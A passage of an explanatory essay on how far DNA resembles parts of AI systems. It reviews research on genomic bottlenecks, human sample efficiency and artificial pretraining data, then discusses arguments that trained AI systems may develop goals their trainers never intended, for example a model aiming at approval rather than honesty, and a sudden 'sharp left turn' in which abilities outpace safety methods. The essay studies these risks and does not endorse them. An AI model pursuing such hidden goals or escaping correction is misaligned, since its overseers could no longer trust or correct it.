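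*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, June 2026) applies the idea to a network that grows. A reservoir is a network whose internal connections are fixed, so training adjusts only the connections that read out the answer. Hamidi and colleagues built one from identical modules of 20 to 80 neurons and gave it memory tasks. In one task, the network receives a stream of zeros and ones and has to report whether the last few digits include an odd or even number of ones. Each time it masters the task, it gains another copy of the module and has to remember one more digit. A small network generates the connections between modules.

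With 80 neurons per module, each module has 6,400 connections to the next. Direct training has to set that many again for every extra digit, while the generator stays almost the same size. In networks with smaller modules, the generated connections also withstood random disturbance better than directly trained ones. They were also much more regular, so a handful of basic patterns could reconstruct most of the connections between 30 modules, while directly trained connections needed more than 20.

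The study used the error on the task to adjust the generator directly. This removes one weakness of the earlier work by Shuvaev and colleagues, in which the generator copied weights that another network had already learned. The study also shows that a generator can wire a larger network without growing much itself, as a genome would have to do when brains expand. But each extra digit requires much the same operation as the last, which suits a generator that repeats itself. The study again used gradient descent instead of evolution, and some generators were slow to start improving, depending on their random starting weights.

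### Candidates for the counterpart of DNA

**Architecture and starting weights.** Zador argues that animals cope so soon after birth because evolution has wired their brains in advance, and that engineers should look for better architectures. Convolutional networks, inspired by the visual system, apply the same small set of weights to every part of a picture, so they don't have to learn what an edge looks like separately for each part. But an untrained convolutional network recognises nothing, while a colt can walk within hours of birth. Zador's "wiring" includes the strengths of connections as well as their layout, so his view fits architecture and starting weights together better than architecture alone.

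Engineers usually choose starting weights at random or copy them from an earlier model. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) evolved them instead. In each generation, every network trained briefly on matching items such as a canary with attributes such as flying, and those that performed best afterwards left offspring. The offspring inherited mutated versions of the weights their parents had before training, so they did not directly inherit anything their parents had learned. After 4,000 generations, the networks still performed poorly before training, but they mastered the task in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.

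This is the reverse of what Shuvaev and colleagues found, probably because Midler and Vazquez selected for performance after training rather than before it. Evolution could favour performance before or after learning, depending on whether an animal has time to learn. However, Midler and Vazquez let the genome list every weight, so they did not show that compact rules could give the same advantage. The journal eLife assessed their evidence as incomplete.

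**The learning rule.** DNA also influences how connections change with experience. In Hebbian learning, the simplest rule neuroscientists propose, a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Such a rule takes up almost no space in a genome if many connections share it. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) evolved Hebbian rules for a simulated four-legged walker that began each trial with random connections. The walker learned to walk when every connection had its own rule, but barely moved when connections had to share a limited set. Palm and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding good shared rules, since another team succeeded by gradually merging similar rules.

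The best learning rule may also depend on a network's wiring. Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, grew small networks from genomes of 54 numbers that described how chemical signals spread and cells divide. The networks had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The best learning rule differed so much between networks that using one fixed setting for all lost at least half the possible benefit. The task is very simple, but the result suggests that wiring and learning rules need to evolve together.

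**Loss and reward functions.** A loss function measures the error that training reduces, and a reward function scores behaviour. Marblestone told Patel that AI researchers have neglected the brain's versions of these functions. Language models mostly train on one simple loss, for predicting the next piece of text. He suspects that evolution produced many loss functions, for different parts of the brain at different ages, so that a child learns the right things in the right order.

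Patel observed that a reward function can be a single line of computer code, so a genome would have room for thousands. A short rule can also have wide effects once learning builds on it. Suppose people inherit a tendency to flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. If another part of the brain learns to predict flinches, it may start to predict one from "spider", a word evolution could not have put in the genome. Marblestone credits this theory to Byrnes.

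Marblestone's evidence comes from atlases of the mouse brain, which show far more specialised cell types in the regions beneath the cortex that produce instincts than in the cortex itself. Wiring a reflex without learning requires neurons with distinctive surface molecules, so a variety of cell types suggests detailed genetic wiring. But the variety doesn't show what the wiring is for, because those regions also control functions such as hunger and body temperature, and a circuit can produce a reflex without giving the rest of the brain any reward to learn from. He calls his view a hunch.

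**Training code.** Byrnes compares the genome with all the code that engineers write to build and train an AI system. Evolution then corresponds to the engineers, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. The code specifies the architecture, the learning rule, the loss function and the method for choosing starting weights, so this comparison includes all the other candidates.

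Byrnes expects people to keep designing learning algorithms themselves. He thinks automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as an image classifier that has to recognise trucks of every shape. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, and testing one can take weeks on a supercomputer.

A commenter on the essay objected that automated search may write the learning code too, citing a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues in which an evolutionary search found temporal-difference learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen only one formula, which he calculated to contain at most 104 bits, to go into thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also made sure that known methods were among the options.

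Byrnes's reply is convincing for that example, but the objection has become stronger since AlphaEvolve successfully redesigned a program that used gradient descent. If AI systems come to design most learning algorithms, Byrnes will have been wrong about who designs them. His comparison between genome and code would still hold, because the code would do the same job whoever wrote it.

A more serious objection is that trained models can contain learning methods that nobody wrote. GPT-3 can read a few examples of a new task and then do it without any change to its weights. Pretraining produced this ability, so some of the learning method is in the weights rather than the code. That fits better with Andrej Karpathy's comparison of pretraining with evolution. Byrnes accepts that GPT-3 learns in a limited sense, but doubts that this is enough for human-level intelligence, because the model cannot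 keep building up its knowledge without further training.

| Part of an AI system | How it resembles DNA | Where the resemblance fails |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Constrains what the system can easily learn (Zador) | Usually provides no working skills before training |
| Starting weights | Can provide skills at birth or speed up learning (Shuvaev and colleagues; Midler and Vazquez) | A genome is too small to list them for a large brain |
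| Learning rule | Short, and controls how experience changes connections (Palm and colleagues) | Says nothing about what is worth learning |
| Loss and reward functions | Short, and steer learning towards what matters (Marblestone) | Need a learner to act on |
| Training code | Exists before learning and specifies the whole process (Byrnes) | Usually contains little knowledge of the world |

### What follows from the comparison

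Training code is the part of an AI system that best matches DNA overall, because both specify a learner before it has any experience. The match is weakest for inherited knowledge, which the head-start objection depends on. A rat is born afraid of the smell of foxes, and a typical training program contains nothing similar. The lack of knowledge in training code therefore doesn't show that babies start with none.

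The genome's small size also doesn't imply that babies know little. One per cent of its capacity is about 62 million bits. The small network that specified a digit recogniser needs about 32,000 bits at 16 bits per number, so nearly 2,000 such networks would fit in that one per cent. In that space, DNA could encode many specific fears, preferences and perceptual skills, though not a long list of facts about the world.

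Intelligence can be hard for evolution to find even if the genome is small. A six-digit safe combination can take up to a million guesses. Similarly, the size of the genome limits how much information each child can inherit through DNA, but not how many variants had to arise before one worked.

Zador suggests that the bottleneck is useful because it forces evolution to find general rules. He notes that a lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so the human genome could have been much bigger. But most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences, and extra space does not help selection add useful information or protect that information from mutation. The experiments had mixed results, with compression helping on some new tasks and slowing learning on others. Engineers therefore have no general reason to expect that shrinking a model's starting description will improve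 its learning.

DNA does not pass on the connections that parents formed while learning, but an engineer can copy every weight of a trained model into its successor. Patel makes the related point that building more into a digital mind should be worthwhile because anyone can copy the result. An AI system can therefore start with far more inherited detail than a newborn, although that detail may not include what helps a child learn quickly.

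## Whether evolution explains why humans learn from so little data

Children learn to talk from far less language than an AI model needs. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, the total by the age of 18 is

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even 20 trillion tokens is about 100,000 times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood.

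The gap is also large for other skills. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Tesla can draw on about 10 billion miles driven by customers using its self-driving software. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years' worth of human games and then 13,300 years' worth of games against itself, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A person can become competitive in under a year. By these measures, current AI has very low sample efficiency, meaning it needs a lot of data to reach a given level of skill.

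One explanation, a strong form of the inheritance claim, is that evolution did for humans what pretraining does for a model. If so, the 210 million words are only the last stage of a much longer training, and a child's way of learning may be no better than a machine's.

### Pretraining as "crappy evolution"

In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* that pretraining is "crappy evolution". He gave the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. That is too soon to have learned by trial and error, so evolution must have built the ability in. Engineers don't know how to repeat evolution, but pretraining also gives a model a lot of knowledge and skill to start from.

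In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy worked on a program that was meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started with random weights and pressed keys at random, so it almost never completed a task and got almost no reward to learn from. Engineers now get much better results by starting with a language model instead of random weights.

Karpathy thinks evolution and pretraining are different processes. Models learn by imitating documents people have put on the internet, so in his view engineers are building "ghosts", not animals. When Patel pointed out that DNA has no room to specify a brain's connections, Karpathy agreed that it must hold something far more compressed, including learning algorithms that take over during life.

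Karpathy also distinguishes the facts a model picks up in pretraining from the general methods it acquires, such as learning from examples in a prompt. He suspects that the facts hold models back, and would like to remove many of them and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. His claim is therefore more modest than the slogan. Evolution and pretraining both speed up later learning, but may do so by supplying quite different things.

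### Whether pretrained models then learn as fast as people

Patel objects that the genome is far too small to hold a pretrained model's weights, though it could hold compact rules and reward functions.

His other objection is harder to answer. If pretraining had supplied what evolution gave humans, a pretrained model should learn each new skill with about as little instruction and practice as an educated adult. Instead, AI companies pay hundreds of specialists per skill to write examples and marking schemes, while an experienced programmer needs far fewer teachers to learn another programming language. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a single practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

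Pretrained models do learn some things quickly. The LessWrong post points out that a leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. But this learning lasts only while the documentation is in the model's context, the text it is currently working with. Patel gave Karpathy the example of Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per training token, but it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy likened the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. Patel's objection is therefore strongest for skills that a model has to keep.

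Models could also learn from less data than companies buy. Companies have had little reason to use less, because new text has been plentiful. According to the LessWrong post, training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much new text, but new text has usually been cheaper.

Skills that are new in human history are another way to test whether evolution explains human learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company SSI, told Patel in November 2025 that evolution may well have given people a great deal of built-in help with vision, hearing and movement. He thinks that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. But selection never favoured anyone for being good at programming or algebra. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, Sutskever argues,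 they probably aren't relying on a complicated prior and may simply have "better machine learning, period".

This is evidence against humans inheriting detailed knowledge of each subject, but evolution could still be the explanation, since selection would also have produced the better way of learning. New skills can also draw on old ones. A student of algebra uses language, memory and a sense of quantity, and has usually had over a thousand hours of arithmetic lessons. The difference between inherited knowledge and a better way of learning still matters to engineers, because they might discover a better learning method that fits in a few pages of code, but might have to rebuild a large body of inherited knowledge piece by piece.

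### Whether the comparison is fair

The LessWrong post argues that most of the gap disappears once we count what people learned beforehand. A teenager who takes 20 hours to learn to drive has already spent well over a decade learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. A network that starts with random weights has to learn all of that from driving data.

Words are also a small part of what a child takes in. The post estimates that each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, and adds 20 per cent for the second eye because the two views overlap. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12, so

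12 million bits × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A collection of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this estimate, the child has received about 15 times as much information through the eyes alone as the model has from text.

Byrnes replied that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are basically as intelligent as anyone else, so abundant sensory data can't be the main source of human intelligence. He believes, from memory, that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of that data. The post's guess is that the other senses add about as much as vision, in which case blindness would only halve the total. Byrnes also objects that a comparison with sighted people should count the pictures models train on. The estimate does show that counting words alone exaggerates the gap, but most visual data may be of little use for learning language.

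The post's next explanation is size. A human brain has perhaps 15 times as many connections as the largest AI models have weights, and larger models need less data. Patel uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 work on language models, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, to argue that this can't account for much:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. When engineers get the best result for a given amount of computation, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so the last term could double without raising the total error. With β at about 0.3, D could then shrink by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. The reduction would be greater for a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text, but still far less than 100,000-fold. Patel concludes that humans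 are on a different curve. That seems right, although we can't tell from the formula whether the difference comes from inherited knowledge or a better learning method.

Size may matter more for self-driving cars, because the network that steers has to run on a computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. The brain has several thousand times as many connections. The post suggests that Tesla has to make up for its small network by training it on a huge number of miles of driving.

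The post also expects programs to need much less data if they learn how their surroundings behave and then practise in a simulation based on what they have learned. EfficientZero V2, which does this for Atari games, beat the human baseline on 15 of 26 games after about two hours of play on each. It did very badly at some of the others, such as Private Eye, where rewards are rare and it scored 100 points against a human baseline of about 70,000.

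Byrnes thinks a comparison with people should include imagined practice. He would still want to know how many games AlphaZero played against itself, even if nearly all of them had been imaginary. People who replay a memory or a chess game in their heads mostly stop noticing their surroundings, so their imagined practice replaces new experience instead of adding to it.

Byrnes describes a fairer test to show that something is missing even when the data are equal. Engineers would give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He is confident that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because otherwise somebody would already have used this easy method to build a self-driving car. The post's author agreed that a few ideas are still missing, but gave a 60 per cent chance that a much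 larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. This version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer.

Byrnes makes a good case that current algorithms cannot do what a teenager does. But his test equalises only their experience, and the teenager starts with an evolved brain. If the algorithm failed, the reason might be that the teenager has a better way of learning, some inherited knowledge, or both.

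### Hiding the familiar parts of a video game

One way to measure how much prior knowledge helps people is to compare how they perform when they can and can't use it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They told players only to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible. They then redrew the game in versions that hid familiar cues but kept the same layout and goal, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

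| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, with coins and ice creams for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As above with disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
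| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key or a spike is helped players, but more general assumptions helped more. The largest single effects came from hiding which things were distinct objects and from removing the rule that similar-looking things behave alike. With all the visual cues hidden, players moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

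Dubey and colleagues checked whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see by giving similar versions of a smaller game to a reinforcement learning program, since the full game was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the player made no significant difference to the program. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network treats similar patterns alike. People therefore slowed down mostly because they could no longer use what they already knew.

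Prior knowledge doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between people and that program. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 inputs and just under a minute, while the program needed about 4 million inputs. At the same rate, 20 minutes of the fully disguised game would take about 60,000 inputs, still far fewer than the program needed for an easier game. But players of the disguised game could still rely on knowing which way things fall and what the arrow keys do, and changing either in the original game raised the average time to about 3 minutes. The program also dates from 2018, and later programs learn from much less data.

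Assumptions can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people assumed that a princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found prizes hidden in the empty space.

The experiment shows how much adults rely on prior knowledge when they play a game, but not whether they inherited or learned it. People have to learn that keys open doors, but an interest in distinct objects is more likely to be inherited. Dubey and colleagues note that infants seem to have a basic idea of objects by two months, use similarity at three to five months and recognise particular objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Players also struggled most when they couldn't use the assumptions that appear earliest. But a two-month-old has already spent several hundred hours awake, so even the earliest assumptions could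 be learned.

### Newborn chicks, and people who cannot see or hear

To separate inheritance from experience, researchers need to control everything an animal sees from birth. They can do this with chicks, which walk soon after hatching and become attached to the first moving object they see. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one in a chamber that displayed a virtual world.

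In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a single moving object and nothing that could hide it. The object then went behind one of two screens and stayed there for two minutes. All eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the correct screen than near the other. They had never seen anything disappear and come back, but they behaved as if the hidden object still existed.

The second experiment gave four chicks evidence against this. Whenever their object went behind one screen, it came out from behind the other, which continuous movement could not explain. The chicks saw this thousands of times. In the test, they still searched near the screen where the object had vanished, as did four chicks raised with normal movement. The groups were small, but every chick showed the same preference.

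That is good evidence that chicks have an expectation that doesn't come from seeing the world, although their brains may still acquire it by a kind of learning. Before a chick hatches, waves of activity cross its retina, and each wave is a connected patch that moves smoothly, much as an object does. Wood and colleagues suggest that these waves train the brain before the chick sees anything. They also note that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump around become worse at tracking hidden objects, so the expectation needs some normal experience to develop properly.

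Other early abilities may need less inherited knowledge than they seem to. Chicks raised with a single object can recognise it from new angles. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) tested whether neural networks could learn to do this from the same views. The networks were vision transformers, which start with few built-in assumptions about images. They were trained on 80,000 images recorded from the viewpoint of a simulated chick, equivalent to about 2.2 hours of looking at ten images a second. They learned to give similar descriptions to images that came within 300 milliseconds of each other, since those usually show the same thing. After this training, they recognised the object from new angles at least as well as real chicks did.

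Unlike the chicks, the networks had help from labels. Before the test, a simple classifier attached to each network learned from labelled images of both objects, taken from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), reinforcement learning programs that had to act in the chicks' environment mostly recognised objects only from familiar angles, while almost all the chicks also recognised them from new ones.

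In a follow-up experiment, *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) found that untrained networks group objects by colour, and that training on a simulated chick's views makes them group objects by shape instead. The switch to shape did not happen when the chick could not move or look around enough to see an object from many sides. A real animal gets these varied views by moving around, so it can learn an ability from good data within days of birth rather than inheriting it.

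Patel argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are just as intelligent as hearing people. But a child whose parents sign gets a full language from birth, and *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that such children reach the same language milestones as children who hear speech. Whatever people inherit for learning language therefore does not depend on sound, but it cannot replace exposure to a language. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* reports that when deaf children get their first language late, the effects can last for life.

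Some visual skills also seem to need long experience. *The Role of Early Visual Experience in Cross‐Signal Dependency Detection* followed 12 children who were born blind and gained sight through surgery. They showed no clear improvement at detecting relationships between signals in the first month after surgery. A group tested several years after surgery did better, but these were different children, so the skill may not have developed as slowly as the comparison suggests.

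Evolution probably gives humans both some expectations about the world and a good way of learning from it, but nobody has measured how much of the 100,000-fold gap in words each explains.

### Giving a language model an artificial prior

If retinal waves train the brain before birth, the genome includes a short recipe for generating training data. Two teams tried something similar with language models in 2026, using artificial data that contained no language.

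Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used 12 × 12 grids of cells, each in one of ten states. A rule updates all the cells at once, basing each cell's new state only on that cell and its neighbours. A small neural network with random weights supplies the rule, and every training sequence has a new rule. The model therefore cannot succeed by memorising, and has to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one.

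After 164 million tokens of this, Lee and colleagues trained the models on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Models with up to 3 billion weights needed 1.3 to 1.6 times less of this data to match models trained from scratch. The artificial stage even worked better than a first stage with 1.6 billion tokens of real text. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, and it disappeared when the researchers reset those layers. The gain on school mathematics problems was small. With 32 attempts at each problem, the share solved rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

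The result shows that a prior containing no facts can speed up learning. But closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 25 separate 1.6-fold savings multiplied together.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a model with about 300 million weights on no real text. Its training data was 150 billion tokens from random "languages", each of which appeared only once. To make each language, a computer connects between 8 and 32 units at random and gives each unit a random formula for updating its value from those of other units. Some units change at every step and others only occasionally, which creates patterns over both short and long distances. At each step, the computer turns the values of eight units into eight zeros and ones, which make up one byte.

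The researchers then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia articles in six languages. They measured how many bits of information it still lacked about each next byte. Pure guessing would give 8. After a million bytes, the figure had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. The model could also continue a sequence of numbers and pick the larger of two three-digit numbers. It picked correctly 97 per cent of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68 per cent when they were close. People also find close numbers harder to compare.

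Predicting bytes is far from understanding a language, and ordinary compression programs also predict bytes quite well. On computer code, the model needed 1.54 bits per byte, while PPMd, a standard compression method, needed 1.82. Real language also had some influence on the prior, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose their generator's settings by how well the resulting models predicted real text. This acted as a small outer loop, much as natural selection can shape what an animal expects without encoding any particular experience in its DNA.

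Given a million bytes of English, or about 200,000 words, the model still predicted text less well than models trained on trillions of tokens. Patel estimates that a child encounters that many words in about 100 waking hours, or roughly a week, and no child can talk that soon. Comparing the model with an 18-year-old would require about a thousand times as much text, far more than its context can hold.

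## Predicting the goals of AI systems from evolution

Evolution shaped what people want as well as how they learn, and several writers use it to predict what goals AI systems will have. In this debate, a goal is an outcome that a system works towards in many different situations, whether or not it has feelings about that outcome. The predictions often start from the same biological facts, but some are alarming and others reassuring.

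### From fitness to unintended goals

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems will pursue things nobody intended. According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a forum post that criticises the book, their main argument is an analogy with natural selection. It has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised our ancestors' fitness.
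2. The result was people who mostly want other things, and who happily use contraception.
3. Training resembles natural selection, because it keeps whatever produces the right behaviour, regardless of the motive behind it.
4. AI systems will therefore probably have goals that their trainers did not intend.

In the book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that these goals are unlikely to resemble human ones. They argue that looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, and the simplest way for a small genome to produce that appearance was to build people who really were good friends. People also had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to work out when lying was safe. Gradient descent needs such shortcuts less, because it can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns in billions of weights.

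They compare a language model to someone locked in a box with trillions of examples of alien conversation and told to predict more of it. That person could learn to predict what drunk or friendly aliens say without becoming drunk or friendly. They also don't think engineers could fix this by training AI in simulated hunter-gatherer tribes, since even rerunning evolution from jellyfish would almost certainly not produce human values again.

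This is a reasonable warning against assuming that a model that talks like a person wants what a person wants. But it relies on differences between gradient descent and natural selection. For the four-step argument to work, Yudkowsky and Soares need a similarity between the two that holds despite all the differences they describe.

### Genes do not specify what an adult wants

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 forum post, partly agrees with the conclusion but rejects the analogy. It argues that no genome could guarantee that every adult, in any environment, would want something as abstract as genetic fitness. If the genome corresponds to training code, as in Byrnes's comparison, the equivalent would be trying to give an AI system the right goals by choosing only its architecture and training settings. Nobody is trying to do that; trainers adjust the weights directly in response to what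 the system does.

Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that people come to value the things they are thinking about when they receive a reward, so someone who never thinks about fitness cannot come to value it. Selection could not favour people who cared about fitness, because nobody had the concept. AI models, by contrast, process text about human values throughout pretraining.

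Eliezer Yudkowsky uses people's taste for ice cream as an example of a desire that selection never aimed at. Quintin Pope, another critic of the analogy, similarly argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that there was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so selection had no chance to act against people who ate too much of it. But engineers who see a model doing something unwanted can train it not to.

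In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope also questions what the modern world shows about evolved minds. A person born today learns from today's surroundings, starting in infancy, so ancient and modern people are more like two training runs than one trained system in two places. The usual story is that evolution trained people on the savannah and they then behaved differently in cities, but no individual moved from one to the other.

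Like Byrnes, Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is a much closer parallel to training than evolution is. On this view, an adult's values correspond to the trained model's goals. Someone who grows up fond of dogs will probably still want dogs to exist after becoming rich and powerful, which suggests values learned early can survive a large increase in ability.

Learning within a lifetime, the closer parallel to AI training, also produces goals that differ from the training signal. People do not simply pursue whatever activates their reward systems. Most would refuse, for example, to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a relative. Similarly, even a perfectly chosen reward might not produce an AI system that aims at what the reward measures, though the system's goals would probably have a lot to do with what earned rewards in training.

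### Do people really fail to pursue fitness?

Other critics reject the claim that people turned out badly by evolution's standard. *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* points out that human numbers have soared as human power has grown. If greater ability had separated people's goals from reproduction, the population should have collapsed.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that people care about their children but not about genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that they are looking for the wrong desire, because selection favours the spread of inherited traits, and DNA is only the material that carries them. If selection favoured making more DNA molecules, animals would gain by packing extra copies of the genome into every cell, which would take few resources. The post concludes that people want roughly what selection favours, since most of them want a future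 with people like themselves in it.

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that loving parents would not feel that almost everything of value had been lost if their children moved from biological bodies to silicon. This shows that parents do not value the DNA itself, but the critics already accept that. Everyday behaviour is better evidence, since a man who mainly wanted to pass on his traits would be eager to donate sperm, and few men are.

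Population growth is also the wrong measure, because fitness is relative. A trait can spread or disappear whether the species is growing or shrinking. The growth from under ten million people to more than eight billion shows that human desires have not been disastrous for the species, but not that people pursue fitness. A fair summary of the evidence, from a commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, is that people have far more children than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, and that whether to call this success is a matter of interpretation.

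### What survives of the argument

The post's most obvious objection is that evolution is not a person and has no goals for people to depart from. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replies that gradient descent has no goals either. The argument relies only on the fact that both processes tend to raise a score.

To apply the test for analogies, we need to know why selection for fitness led to other goals in humans. One reason is that selection acts on behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. Parents might feed their children out of love or because they have calculated their genetic interests. The other reason is that the genome is small and nobody had a concept of fitness.

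Like evolution, AI training shapes goals through behaviour. A model might give honest answers in training because it aims at honesty or because it aims at approval, and both aims would earn the same reward whenever honest answers please the person marking them. More weights may make this problem worse, since more arrangements of weights can produce the same answers. The limits on the genome do not apply to AI, because trainers can adjust every weight and models have learned the relevant concepts.

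Evolution shows that a search for high scores can produce a mind with other goals. But because nobody knows how much of the human outcome each connection explains, it doesn't show how likely this is in AI or how far those goals will be from the intended ones. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also accepts the weak claim that this can happen. Another commenter there observes that the claim can be made without evolution, which is only one example, because a good score alone never shows how a complicated system achieved it.

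Defenders of the analogy think human evolution deserves special weight. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional debate, the pessimist says he keeps returning to it because it is the only known case of an outer loop producing a general intelligence. That was a good reason to study it before capable AI systems existed. But a single case that differs from AI training in such important ways can't justify the "probably" in the argument's last step.

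### Whether AI abilities will suddenly outrun training

The second prediction concerns how fast abilities grow, and it affects goals because a sudden jump might leave no time to correct them. AI safety researchers call the jump a "sharp left turn". The argument runs:

1. Evolution slowly produced brains that could learn.
2. Those brains then gained abilities far faster than selection could add them.
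3. Training may also produce a system that learns in its own way, faster than training can improve it.
4. AI abilities may therefore jump suddenly, and safety methods that worked on weaker systems may fail.

Pope replies that the human jump came specifically from culture. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Through culture, people could pass on some of what they had learned, so each generation started with better information than the one before.

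He estimates the effect by supposing that a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, that makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

If only one ten-thousandth of this learning enters the culture, about 120,000 updates survive for each round of natural selection. Pope therefore estimates that culture changes about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

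The estimate is rough, since nobody knows how much a brain update is worth compared with a generation of selection, but the conclusion does not require them to be equal. Suppose each surviving update is worth one bit, and selection gains 600 bits per generation, the generous limit calculated earlier for 10,000 individuals. The surviving part of one person's learning would still be worth 200 times as much as a generation of selection. Once brains could pass on what they learned, a jump was likely even if the brains hardly improved.

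AI companies do not discard learning on that scale. They put most of the computation for a new model into one large training run, instead of training millions of small models and deleting them. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. One research method spent 10 to 40 times as much computation in an inner loop as in the outer loop, but later work achieved about the same results with almost no inner loop.

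Companies often do train a new model from scratch, which wastes what they spent on the old one. But the waste is small by comparison. If a company trains one leading model a year, and each takes 3.6 times as much computation as the last, all the earlier models together took

1/3.6 + 1/3.6² + 1/3.6³ + … ≈ 0.38

times as much as the newest. Reusing all of that would help, but it wouldn't release anything like a billionfold reserve.

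Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly by other routes. AI systems might speed up AI research, or they might collect new data to improve themselves, for example by running biology experiments and learning from the results. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and to leave time for experiments. He considers it riskier for models to choose their own data, because models' values come mostly from their training data, and repeated rounds of data collection could move those values away from human ones.

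Pope also expects most safety methods to keep working as models improve, and lists existing methods and recent advances that he thinks would not seriously interfere with one another. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, because a new architecture could break them. He urges researchers to test these predictions.

### Replies to Pope

Culture alone may not explain the human jump. Many animals pass on something besides genes, as when beavers leave dams to their descendants. If preserving knowledge was so beneficial and so many species had a way to start, it is puzzling that only humans gained those benefits. Perhaps culture can build on itself only once brains reach some level of ability. In that case, steady improvement in individual brains could still have led to a sudden change, and steady improvement in AI might too.

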